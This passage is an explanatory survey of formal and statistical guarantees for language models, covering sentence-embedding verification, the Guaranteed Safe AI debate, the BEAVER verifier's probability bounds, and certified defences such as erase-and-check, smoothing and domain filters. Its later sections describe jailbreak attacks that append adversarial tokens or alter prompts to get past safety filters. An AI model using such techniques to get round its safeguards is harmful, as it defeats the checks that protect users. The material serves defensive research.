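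In earlier tests with human judges, similar replacements had generally kept a text's label. But one of Jia and colleagues' illustrations replaces "best" with "better", which weakens the praise. The lists also leave out most ways of rewording a sentence, so a certificate of this kind doesn't cover a changed word order, an added clause or a free paraphrase.

### Verifying regions of sentence embeddings

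Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, consider a property that word lists can't capture. Proposed laws would require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when a user asks. The system must therefore recognise that questions such as "Are you a Robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?" mean the same thing.

One option is a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one embedding and ideally places sentences with similar meanings close together. A small classifier reads the embedding and decides whether the sentence asks about the chatbot's identity. A verifier can check that this classifier gives the same label everywhere in some region around the embedding of a known question. This is the method used for images, with an embedding in place of the pixels.

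Most points in a box around a sentence's embedding aren't the embedding of any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and meanings the *embedding gap*. The box contains infinitely many points, while the number of sentences below any given length is finite. A verifier can therefore prove a property of infinitely many points and still cover no sentence that a user will type except the one at the centre.

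Making the region larger helps only up to a point. Casadio and colleagues found that small regions contained few new sentences, and that larger ones contained more but were harder to verify. Image classifiers have a similar problem. Geng and colleagues found that verified neighbourhoods of training pictures contained none of the test pictures, although every point in those neighbourhoods was at least a picture.

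Casadio and colleagues got better results by basing the shape on variants of a sentence. They generated variants with misspellings, changed words and complete rephrasings, then drew a box around their embeddings and rotated it to fit the points more closely. For instance, the smallest upright box around the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) has an area of 4, but a box turned by 45 degrees can be almost as thin as a line. The classifier was easier to verify on these boxes than on regions of a fixed radius, and the boxes also contained more unseen sentences. Training the classifier against attacks inside the boxes made verification even easier.

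The embedding gap can also put sentences with a different meaning inside a region. Casadio and colleagues used the language model Vicuna to rephrase the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the encoder places this sentence inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. They therefore recommend measuring how often this happens and reporting it next to the share of regions verified.

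### What a safeNLP proof covers

The safeNLP benchmark in the annual verification competition is built the same way. The tools verify only the classifier, which has about 4,200 parameters, and not the much larger sentence encoder that supplies its 30 inputs.

Each proof shows that the classifier gives the original sentence's correct label to every sentence whose embedding falls inside one box, including the variants used to draw it. It doesn't show that the encoder will place the next user's wording in that box, or that all the sentences inside have the same meaning. It also doesn't cover what the chatbot does after the classifier has recognised the question.

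Once a user has typed a sentence, the proof adds little, because running the classifier would give the label as quickly as checking whether the sentence's embedding lies in a verified box. The proof is useful mainly as evidence about sentences that nobody has typed yet, and the embedding gap limits this use the most.

The counterexamples are also hard to interpret. A counterexample for an image classifier is a picture that people can look at, as Afzal and colleagues did, but one in safeNLP is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. Some of the 647 counterexamples that Kaulen and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN may therefore be failures that no user could trigger.

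Extending the proof to the encoder would at least link the boxes to actual words. The verifier could start from lists of replacements for each word and follow them through the whole system. But sentence encoders are usually transformers, so the verifier would need tight bounds on attention and normalisation in a network much larger than it can handle.

### Whether harm can be a property

Labeling text is a small part of what people want from a chatbot. They also want it not to cause harm, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can state this requirement as a formal property.

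*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's output, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the output will lead only to acceptable outcomes, either with certainty or with high enough probability.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough, and he would rather study the threats directly. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, and doesn't oppose formal methods in general. His example of an unrealistic demand is proof that every sequence a DNA synthesis machine makes is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the DNA and RNA in the human body does, so they can't yet write the specification,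 let alone model the effects.

Andrew Dickson made a similar argument in 2024, which Nora Ammann quotes and answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Dickson points out that engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely. In his view, proofs can cover only simplified models of the world, so people shouldn't expect a proof that a chatbot will never misinform anyone.

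Proving that a language model's responses won't spread misinformation would require both a specification and a world model, since even a perfect version of one couldn't replace the other. The specification would have to define misinformation, even though a true statement can mislead when someone repeats it out of context. The world model would have to predict who will read a response, what they already believe and where they will repeat it.

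Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that the critics have misunderstood the proposal. A biosafety board, not a program, would judge which DNA is safe and list the permitted sequences. A *gatekeeper*, a simple program between the AI system and the machine, would refuse any sequence not on the list, and the proof would cover only that refusal. More generally, he wants engineers to choose precise, coarse safety rules and design systems that provably obey them. He agrees that verifying a transformer's internal calculations is unlikely to be practical.

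This answers Hatfield-Dodds's example, because the board takes responsibility for the biology and the proof covers only a comparison with a list. The approach is harder to apply to conversation, because a chatbot limited to pre-approved responses would be easy to verify but would no longer be a general chatbot.

Omohundro also argues that any safety property that holds must have a formal proof, because of Gödel's completeness theorem. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for a statement that is written in a formal language and follows from the stated axioms, so it doesn't help with a property that nobody has managed to write formally.

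Other replies to Dickson weaken the guarantee to make it achievable. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can limit the probability of harm instead of requiring that harm never happens. But calculating that probability still requires a definition of harm.

Ammann suggests using a model built to overestimate the danger. To rule out a dangerous virus, for example, scientists could check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and reject the DNA if so, without simulating a whole human body. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would err towards caution, like a relaxation in a verifier, which may reject a safe network but never accepts an unsafe one.

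The two sides disagree less about text than their titles suggest. Ammann writes that she doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open that specifying safety formally "seems intractable". She has more hope for power grids, supply chains and software. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could formally specify that an AI system won't exploit human psychology, or build a model of psychology that errs only on the safe side. The dispute is mostly about machines and infrastructure, and neither side has offered a formal definition of a harmless response.

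### One response and two readers

Without such a definition, researchers can prove a narrower property, formalise what it means to follow rules, or let a fixed program decide what counts as harmful. All three approaches have difficulty with a response that is harmless to one reader and dangerous to another.

Casadio and colleagues mention a user who asks whether it's safe to take painkillers with a glass of wine. Suppose the chatbot answers that one glass is fine with the recommended dose. This may be harmless for most healthy adults, but it could be dangerous for someone with liver disease. If both people ask the same question and get this answer, the text is identical, so any property defined only on the text must either forbid a harmless answer or allow a dangerous one.

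A narrower property avoids this choice by not mentioning harm. For example, it might require every response that names both alcohol and a listed painkiller to include a fixed warning about liver disease. A program can check this by searching the response for particular words, and both readers get the warning. But the rest of the response can still be wrong, the property doesn't apply if the drug name used isn't on the list, and somebody has to think of liver disease in advance.

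Xue (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, formalises rule-following with simple logic. Suppose the rules are "if A then B", "if A then C", "if D then E" and "if C and E then F", and the known facts are A and D. A correct reasoner first adds B, C and E, and then F. Xue defines a correct reasoner as one that keeps the facts it already has (monotonicity), applies every rule whose conditions hold (maximality) and adds nothing that doesn't follow (soundness, which here describes the reasoner and not a verifier).

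This handles part of the wine example. Suppose one rule is "if the reader has liver disease, advise against alcohol". If the reader mentioned the disease earlier in the conversation, a model that drops that fact violates monotonicity, and a model that keeps it but doesn't apply the rule violates maximality. If the reader never mentioned it, a perfect reasoner can still give the dangerous answer. A further rule could require the chatbot to ask about liver disease first, so that it could answer readers with and without the disease differently.

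Asking doesn't help when a reader has a reason to lie. A burglar who wants to know how to open a lock can claim to be a locksmith, and the conversation is then identical to one with a real locksmith. There is also a gap between the text and the logic, similar to the embedding gap, because something has to decide which sentences count as stating fact A. Xue found that real language models broke rules in ways that matched the theory's predictions. This supports the theory as a description of their behaviour, but it doesn't prove that any particular model follows its rules.

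The remaining option is to accept an *oracle*, a fixed program that decides whether a complete response satisfies the property. For some properties, such as whether a response is a correctly formatted date, a program can capture exactly what people want. For harm, the oracle might be a list of forbidden phrases or another neural network trained on human judgements. The property is then precise by definition, and anyone with the program can test it and dispute its verdicts.

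The experiment by Afzal and colleagues suggests how often such a stand-in might be wrong. They used groups of classifiers to imitate an expert's view of the counterexamples, then checked the verdicts by hand. The classifiers were wrong on 57 of the 695 MNIST counterexamples (8%) and 31 of the 615 from CIFAR-10 (5%). An oracle for harm will probably be wrong more often, because people agree less about harm than about digits or pictures of cats and lorries.

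In the wine example, the oracle gives the same verdict for both readers, and more training cannot make it right for both. Its errors also limit what a proof can show about harm. Suppose a verifier proves that, for some prompt, a model's response satisfies the oracle with probability at least 99%. The probability of a harmful response could still be well above 1%, because the model may often give responses that the oracle wrongly accepts.

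## Computing sound bounds on a language model's responses

A language model usually picks its tokens at random, so nobody can prove which response the next user will get. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN also analyse only a single forward pass (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*), while a response takes one pass per token. Neither fact rules out a deterministic guarantee, because the probabilities behind the random choices are fixed.

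### Certainty about a probability

Nobody can predict the next roll of a fair die, but the probability of a six is exactly 1/6. In the same way, a model's weights and a prompt together fix the probability of every response, and so also the total that Wadhwa and colleagues set out to compute:

P = the sum of μ(s) over all complete responses s that satisfy the oracle.

Here μ(s) is the probability of response s. The guarantee concerns the oracle's verdicts, whether or not they match what people mean by harm.

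P describes random behaviour, but it is a fixed number, so a proof that it lies between 0.63 and 0.88 is a deterministic guarantee. Sampling gives a weaker result. If 1,000 random responses contain no violation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, puts the probability of a violation below 0.37% with 95% confidence, but an unlucky sample can make that limit wrong.

Computing P exactly would mean checking every possible response, and there are far too many. Almost all are so unlikely that they hardly affect the sum, so one option is to check only the likely ones.

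Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) computed such bounds in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. At each step, their program keeps the most likely tokens until they cover a chosen share of the probability, such as 80%, or until it reaches a maximum number of tokens. It does not explore the text that could follow the other tokens. For the opening "The player won because", they calculated a 3.65% probability that the model Mistral-7B would produce text leaning towards male terms within five tokens. This figure is exact if only the kept tokens are counted, but it is only a lower bound for the full model. Keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps can leave as little as 33% of the total in the calculation, and the cap on the number of tokens can reduce this further.

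### The tree of partial responses

BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, also explores likely responses first, but tracks how much probability it hasn't yet examined. It builds a tree whose root is the empty response. Each branch adds one token, and each node stores the probability that the model's response starts with the tokens on the path to it.

The tree has three kinds of leaf. A *satisfying* leaf is a complete response that the oracle has accepted, and a *violating* leaf is one that it has rejected. An *unresolved* leaf is either a partial response or a complete one that the oracle hasn't checked yet. The leaves' probabilities always add up to 1, because a node's children divide its probability among themselves. This gives the two bounds:

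lower bound = total probability of the satisfying leaves,

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the violating leaves.

The lower bound is calculated by assuming that every unresolved leaf will end in a violation, and the upper bound by assuming that none will. The bounds differ by the total probability of the unresolved leaves.

BEAVER starts with the root as its only leaf, so the bounds are 0 and 1. It repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf is a complete response, the oracle checks it, which requires no forward pass. If it is partial, one forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token, and BEAVER adds a leaf for each. Adding leaves doesn't change the bounds, and each check can only bring them closer together. A user can therefore stop BEAVER at any point and still have sound bounds.

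Suppose the first token can be A, B or C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After A, the response ends with probability 0.9, and the oracle accepts it. After B, it ends with probability 0.6, and the oracle rejects it.

| Step | Forward passes so far | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the empty response into A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expand A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The oracle accepts the response "A" (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63) | 2 | 0.63 | 1 |
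| Expand B | 3 | 0.63 | 1 |
| The oracle rejects the response "B" (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12) | 3 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The unresolved leaves are C (probability 0.1), the longer responses that begin with A (0.07), and the longer responses that begin with B (0.08). Their probabilities add up to 0.25, which is the gap between the bounds.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt *risky* if P is below a chosen threshold and *safe* otherwise. With their threshold of 0.9, three forward passes are enough to certify this prompt as risky, since P can't exceed 0.88 whatever the remaining responses contain. Certifying it as safe would require a lower bound of at least 0.9. When the threshold lies between the two bounds, the prompt can't yet be classified.

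### Why the most probable leaf comes first

The user chooses a tolerance ε, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above ε. This ε is unrelated to the size of an image perturbation. With ε = 0.1, BEAVER would stop after the three passes in the example, because C has a probability of exactly 0.1 and the other unresolved leaves have less.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that expands one partial response per forward pass can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER. Any such verifier has to expand every partial response with a probability above ε, which in this example means the empty response, A and B. A response's probability can't rise as it gets longer, so each partial response is at most as likely as the shorter ones leading to it. BEAVER always expands the most probable leaf, and therefore expands all the required partial responses before any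 others.

This makes BEAVER optimal at eliminating large unresolved leaves, but not necessarily at narrowing the gap. Suppose one leaf has probability 0.3 and splits into thousands of continuations, while another has probability 0.2 and ends after one more token. BEAVER expands the 0.3 leaf first, although expanding the other would narrow the gap by 0.2 almost at once. A verifier cannot determine in advance which leaf will narrow the gap faster, but it can use a heuristic. Wadhwa and colleagues tried a rule that favours branches where violations have already been found. On 300 coding prompts, it certified 105 as risky and 73 as safe, compared with 103 and 54 for BEAVER's usual rule, but used 30% more forward passes.

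Using the full vocabulary would add about 150,000 leaves per expansion. BEAVER keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping when they cover 99% of the probability or when it has 500. It also limits the number of unresolved leaves it stores. The upper bound counts everything BEAVER drops as possibly acceptable, so both bounds stay sound. In the experiments on code and toxicity, an expansion added about five or six leaves on average.

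For some oracles, BEAVER can also stop early on a branch. In one of the paper's examples, a model suggests a command for listing files, and the oracle rejects any response that contains the commands "rm" or "chmod" or the name of a password file. Nothing the model adds after "rm" can make the response acceptable, so BEAVER can reject the whole branch as soon as the word appears. At ε = 0.08, BEAVER without early stopping needs eight passes to obtain bounds of 0.58 and 0.91, which leave the prompt undecided. Stopping early saves three passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83, which certifies the prompt as risky.

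### Results for five models

The revised 2026 version of the paper tests BEAVER on three tasks, using five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In the privacy task, the model completes a person's email address, and the oracle rejects any response that contains one of 3,294 addresses from the leaked emails of the energy company Enron. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program, and fixed rules check for insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a provocative sentence, and a small neural network called Detoxify scores the result. Responses are limited to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the other two.

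Each task has 300 prompts, which combine ordinary requests with instructions designed to make the model misbehave, so the results apply to models under attack, not in everyday use. The table gives the number of prompts that BEAVER certified as risky, certified as safe, or left undecided.

| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
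| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |
| All five | 768 / 641 / 91 | 592 / 214 / 694 | 969 / 218 / 313 |

BEAVER decided 94% of the privacy prompts, where a few addresses account for most of the probability, but only 79% of the toxicity prompts and 54% of the code prompts. "Safe" is a weak label, because a prompt can be labeled safe even if one response in ten violates the property. BEAVER could not verify a much stricter threshold with these settings. To show that violations have a probability below one in a million, it would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability, yet it drops up to 1% at every expansion.

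Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws random responses and adds the exact probability of each new one to the matching bound. This verifier's results are also sound, but repeated responses add no information, and it recomputes tokens it has already explored. BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many code prompts as risky and 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts, with fewer forward passes. The sampling verifier left 889 code prompts and 1,172 toxicity prompts undecided. On privacy, the two methods gave nearly the same results, but sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes.

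The factor of 7.6 doesn't measure an advantage over ordinary statistical testing. On toxicity, BEAVER's upper bound on the probability of a non-toxic response averaged 0.317 for Gemma-3-12B, so on average at least 68% of the probability belonged to toxic responses. If seven out of ten randomly sampled responses are toxic, the Clopper–Pearson interval puts the probability of a toxic response above 34% with 95% confidence. Sampling ten short responses takes at most 320 forward passes, while BEAVER used an average of 595 per prompt for this model. BEAVER's advantage over sampling is that an unlucky sample can't make its result wrong.

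Verifying one prompt took about two minutes on code and toxicity, and 3.5 seconds on privacy. Since 32 prompts ran at once, all 300 prompts in a task took less than 25 minutes. The 70-billion-parameter model ran on two GPUs and the others on one. Each pass is slower on a larger model, but a larger model doesn't necessarily need more passes. On toxicity, the 70-billion-parameter model needed an average of 511 passes per prompt, while the 4-billion-parameter model needed 560. BEAVER doesn't have to bound anything inside the network, so it doesn't need the tables of coefficients that make linear bounds so hard to compute for language models.

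More computation settles some of the undecided prompts, with diminishing returns. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this on the code prompts with Qwen3-4B:

| Tolerance ε | Average forward passes | Average gap between the bounds | Risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 100 / 24 / 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 104 / 53 / 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 108 / 93 / 99 |

The bounds hold only for the method of choosing tokens that was used to compute them. The main experiments use the model's unaltered probabilities, but many chatbots sharpen them to favour likely tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues also verified Qwen3-4B with a typical sharpened setting, which reduced the number of undecided code prompts from 144 to 9. Of the rest, 102 were risky and 189 were safe. When the model always took the most likely token, no prompts remained undecided. A company can verify the settings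 it uses, but anyone who downloads an open model can choose different ones.

Rounding affects these guarantees as it does those for image classifiers. Two identical runs gave different verdicts for 3 to 6 of 300 prompts because the software running the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. BEAVER's calculation is sound only for the probabilities it receives, so a prompt whose bound is very close to the threshold can get a different verdict on another run.

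### Bounding harm from one side

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree, but only for harmful responses. The total probability of the harmful responses they find is a sound lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. In the example with A, B and C, finding the response "B" would show that this probability is at least 0.12. That is enough to certify the prompt as risky, but a lower bound cannot certify a prompt as safe, because the unexplored branches might contain more harmful responses.

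To find harmful branches, the method runs the model on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses and averages its internal activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with harm. The search then favours likely branches whose activations point in this direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful responses, but the bound is still sound because it counts only responses that the oracle rejected.

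The guided search helps most when harmful responses are rare. In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked a model with 3 billion parameters for the ingredients of an explosive, and the oracle checked each response for certain chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling found no violations, so its 95% interval for the probability of a violation ran from 0 to 5.2%. The guided search proved that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million, and it also found violating responses that developers could use in further training.

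When harm is common, the method can do much worse than sampling. For a prompt about robbing a bank, 8.6% of the sampled responses from a larger model broke the rule (95% interval 2.4% to 20.7%). The guided search proved only that the probability was at least 4 in a billion. That bound is certain but has little practical use, because it is compatible with almost any level of risk.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and gave it as many forward passes as BEAVER had used on each prompt. On 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, it certified 20 as risky, while BEAVER certified 47. The differences were smaller in three other comparisons, such as 12 against 19 on code for Qwen3-4B. These results come from BEAVER's developers, but the guided search can't certify safe prompts regardless of how they implemented it.

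### Longer responses

Many useful responses are much longer than 32 tokens, but the number of forward passes needed for a fixed tolerance ε grows at most linearly with length. Partial responses of the same length have a total probability of at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can have a probability above ε. BEAVER therefore needs fewer than L/ε passes for responses of up to L tokens. With 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, the limit is 32,000 passes, and the average on code was about 1,140.

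At a fixed tolerance, the bounds become useless for long responses. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens. It was as low as 1.2 at the start of responses from models trained to follow instructions, compared with about 12 before that training. If a model had 1.2 choices at every step, it would have about 18 typical responses of 16 tokens, 340 of 32 tokens and 4 × 10^39 of 500 tokens. Each 500-token response would have a probability far below any practical tolerance, so BEAVER would leave nearly all of them unresolved.

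Yang and colleagues also found that the number of choices usually falls as a response continues. This helps, but even an average of 1.05 choices per token would give about 40 billion typical responses of 500 tokens.

Response length is a bigger problem for proving that a prompt is safe than for proving that it is risky. BEAVER can certify a prompt as risky once it has found violations with a total probability above 10%, and these may occur in the first few words. If nothing later in the response can undo a violation, as with the toxicity oracle, the certificate also holds for longer responses. Certifying a prompt as safe requires finding complete, acceptable responses with a total probability of at least 90%, and the certificate doesn't cover anything the model might write after the length limit.

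Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues partly avoided the problem this creates by sampling 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and using BEAVER only on the short answer that followed each chain. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 301 of the 500 toxicity chains contained a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify only one of the answers that followed them as safe. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and too much of the probability was spread over wordings whose individual probabilities fell below the tolerance.

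In 164 chains, the same model drafted code that the oracle accepted, but for 80 of them BEAVER certified the answer that followed as risky. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line. BEAVER's bounds are deterministic for each sampled chain, but any conclusion about the model's other chains is statistical.

### More than one prompt

Each pair of bounds applies to one exact prompt, so changing a single word requires computing new bounds. To draw conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treat their 300 prompts as a random sample from a larger collection. BEAVER certified 155 of the 300 code prompts for Llama-3.3-70B as risky, so with 95% confidence it would certify between 45.9% and 57.4% of the whole collection as risky. At the same confidence level, at least 45.9% of the collection is actually risky, but the true share could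 exceed 57.4% because some of the undecided prompts may be risky too.

The code collection contains only 4,096 prompts, made by combining each of 32 requests with 128 sets of instructions. BEAVER averages 4.7 seconds per prompt when running 32 at once, so it could check them all in less than six hours without using statistics. But no such collection can include every prompt users might type.

Some specialised models have few possible inputs. Spieker and colleagues studied a small transformer that plans how to manufacture a part. It has a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and its six input features allow only 7,840 different parts. For every part in the test sets, they computed sound upper and lower bounds using a tree of partial responses much like BEAVER's. One version of the model had produced the correct plan for every test part when it always took the most likely token. They found that it still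 gave more than 9% of its probability to other outputs, which could appear if the model sampled its tokens.

Another approach covers every prompt but bounds only one response at a time. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, add a filter that uses a second, smaller model trained only on permitted topics. The second model never sees the prompt, so nobody can manipulate it by rewording a request. Suppose it gives a response y of N tokens the probability G(y). The filter lets y through only if the main model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), where k sets how strict the filter is. If the system makes up to T attempts before it declines to answer, then for every possible prompt

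probability of y ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

For example, if G(y) is 10^−30, N is 20, k is 2 and T is 1, no prompt can make the system produce y with a probability above about 10^−18. But this limit applies only to one exact wording. Emde and colleagues point out that adding up the limits for all forbidden responses is intractable. Even with a limit of 10^−10 for each response, the total would exceed 1 if there were more than 10 billion ways to phrase the forbidden content. The guarantee also covers only the filtered system, and anyone with the main model's weights can run that model without the filter.

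### Enumerating outputs instead of bounding inputs

Like many image verifiers, BEAVER uses branch and bound. Those verifiers split the inputs or the neurons' states, whereas BEAVER fixes the input and splits the set of possible responses. It runs the model normally, without replacing any part of the network with a relaxation, so its bounds are loose only because it hasn't examined some responses.

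Finding out what an image classifier does with one picture takes a single forward pass. The comparable task for a language model took BEAVER hundreds of passes per prompt on code and toxicity, and its bounds were often too loose to show whether the probability was above or below 90%. Verifying local robustness would require similar bounds for every prompt in a perturbation set. If each of ten words in a prompt has three options, BEAVER would need about 77 hours to check all 59,049 prompts at the speed it reached on code. With twenty such words, it would need about 520 years.

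A verifier could avoid this by bounding each token's probability over the whole set of prompts and then multiplying the bounds along each branch. This would require tight bounds on a full-size transformer, which current methods can't provide. Small errors would also grow with the length of the response. If the verifier bounded every token's probability to within 10%, its bounds on the probability of a 32-token response would run from about 0.03 to 21 times the true value.

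## Other guarantees for language models and what they give up

BEAVER's bounds cover one prompt at a time and become loose after a few dozen tokens. Other methods give guarantees for many prompts at once but have other limitations. Some verify only a filter in front of the model. Others rely on sampling, which leaves a chance of error, or work only on tiny transformers.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it takes for granted | Type |
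|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting tokens and filtering what remains | Every way of adding up to a fixed number of tokens to a prompt | The filter flags the original prompt | Deterministic |
| Averaging over randomly altered prompts | Every way of changing a few tokens | A sampled estimate of how often the altered prompts get the right label | Statistical |
| Testing randomly chosen prompts | The average over a stated collection of prompts | The program that judges the responses is right | Statistical |
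| Fitting a curve to the model's scores | Random variants of one sentence | The scores follow a normal distribution | Statistical, if the curve fits |
| Proofs from a model's internal workings | Every input of a small arithmetic task | Exact arithmetic | Deterministic |

### Filters that check shortened prompts

Attackers can often get a chatbot to answer a harmful request by adding a string of odd tokens to it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence called erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt harmful or safe. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then deletes up to d tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter after each deletion. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, erase-and-check labels the whole prompt harmful.

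Suppose the filter flags "how do I build a bomb", and an attacker adds three tokens to the end. With d = 20, one of the shortened versions removes exactly those three tokens, which leaves the original request. A deterministic filter always gives the same text the same label, so it flags this version and the attack fails, whatever the three tokens are. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 21 runs of the filter cover all 10^100 possible additions of 20 tokens.

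The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, so the filter can be a network of any size. But it guarantees only that added text can't undo the filter's verdict. If the filter misses the original request, there is no guarantee for any longer version, so the certified accuracy on harmful prompts is the filter's accuracy on unaltered ones. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% for the language model Llama 2, which they instructed to act as a filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts for DistilBERT, a much smaller encoder that they trained for the task. Llama 2's verdicts varied at random, so the 92% is a statistical estimate.

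Erase-and-check also shortens innocent prompts, which causes false alarms. "How do I build a bomb disposal robot" becomes "how do I build a bomb" after a few deletions. A better filter can't solve this, because the guarantee requires erase-and-check to reject any flagged prompt with up to d tokens added. In tests on safe prompts written by ChatGPT, erase-and-check labelled at least 97% correctly with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. Those prompts probably included few like the robot question.

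The amount of computation depends on where attackers may add tokens. For a 20-token prompt that may contain up to six added tokens, the filter has to run 7 times if the additions can only be at the end, 106 times if they form one block anywhere, and 60,460 times if they can be scattered. Even with the small filter, Kumar and colleagues needed an average of 28 seconds per prompt for six scattered tokens.

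Checking only a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of the prompts from one attack algorithm. But it gives up the certificate, because the random selection may leave out the version that matches the original request. Even the full method doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, since deleting text can't restore the original wording.

The response filter by Emde and colleagues, which uses a second model trained only on permitted topics, provides a guarantee that holds for every prompt, but it also blocks some useful answers. In a test on medical questions, the model scored 73.4% without the filter. It scored 66.7% when the filter was set so that no prompt could produce any response on a list of off-topic test responses with a probability above 10^−5, and 47.7% when that limit was 10^−10. The second model also doesn't take the question as input, so it can't assess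 an answer in context. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a sensible reply to a question about tax reports but a terrible one to a question about how often to shower.

### Randomly altered prompts

Randomized smoothing for images adds Gaussian noise to every pixel. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that this makes no sense for tokens, which come from a fixed list with no values in between. Smoothing methods for text instead mask tokens or replace them at random, and average a classifier's outputs over many altered copies of the text.

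A simple version of the argument shows how masking gives a guarantee. Suppose the method masks each token with probability 0.9, and an attacker has changed two tokens. Both are hidden in 81% of the copies, which look exactly like masked copies of the original prompt, so the attacker can affect the verdict on at most 19% of the copies. If the classifier flags 95% of the copies of the original, it flags at least 76% of the copies of the altered prompt, which is a majority.

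The same calculation covers up to five changed tokens. With a masking probability of 0.5, it wouldn't cover even one, because the attacker could affect half the verdicts. A strong guarantee therefore needs a classifier that can recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its words.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) computed the worst case more precisely for classifiers that detect harmful prompts. With random token replacement, a detector based on GPT-4o kept its classification for an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. When attackers could change only a region at the end, a detector based on Llama-3-8B kept its classification for an average of 6.41 changed tokens. Both averages are well below the 20 tokens that known attacks often use.

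Erase-and-check gives stronger guarantees partly because it has to prevent only one kind of error, a harmful prompt passing as safe. Smoothing also takes more computation. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) objects that a smoothed language model needs orders of magnitude more than the original, and that the guarantee doesn't apply to the original. *CluCERT* (2025) reduces the computation by taking replacement words from a dictionary of synonyms instead of generating them with a language model. It also removes less important parts of the input first, and its certificate applies to the text that remains.

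Some certificates also depend on an assumption about the attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the attack worked. If the attack fails on each copy independently with probability 0.8, it fails on at least five out of ten copies 99.4% of the time. The 0.8 comes from assuming that the attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. That may be reasonable for a fragile string of odd tokens, but an attack written in ordinary sentences could still work after many such changes.

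### Randomly chosen prompts

Another way to cover many prompts is to bound the average failure rate over a stated distribution, meaning a rule for generating prompts at random. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 independent prompts from such a distribution, runs the model once on each and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^1000.

This equals 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the failure rate is at most about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson limit is slightly higher, at 0.37%, because half of the 5% is used for a lower bound. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million samples without a failure.

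A low average failure rate does not guarantee that a model will handle a deliberately chosen prompt correctly. If all 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens are equally likely, a model with a failure rate of 0.3% could still fail every time on 3 × 10^97 of them, and an attacker needs to find only one. Similarly, an image classifier can withstand random noise but fail on adversarial examples.

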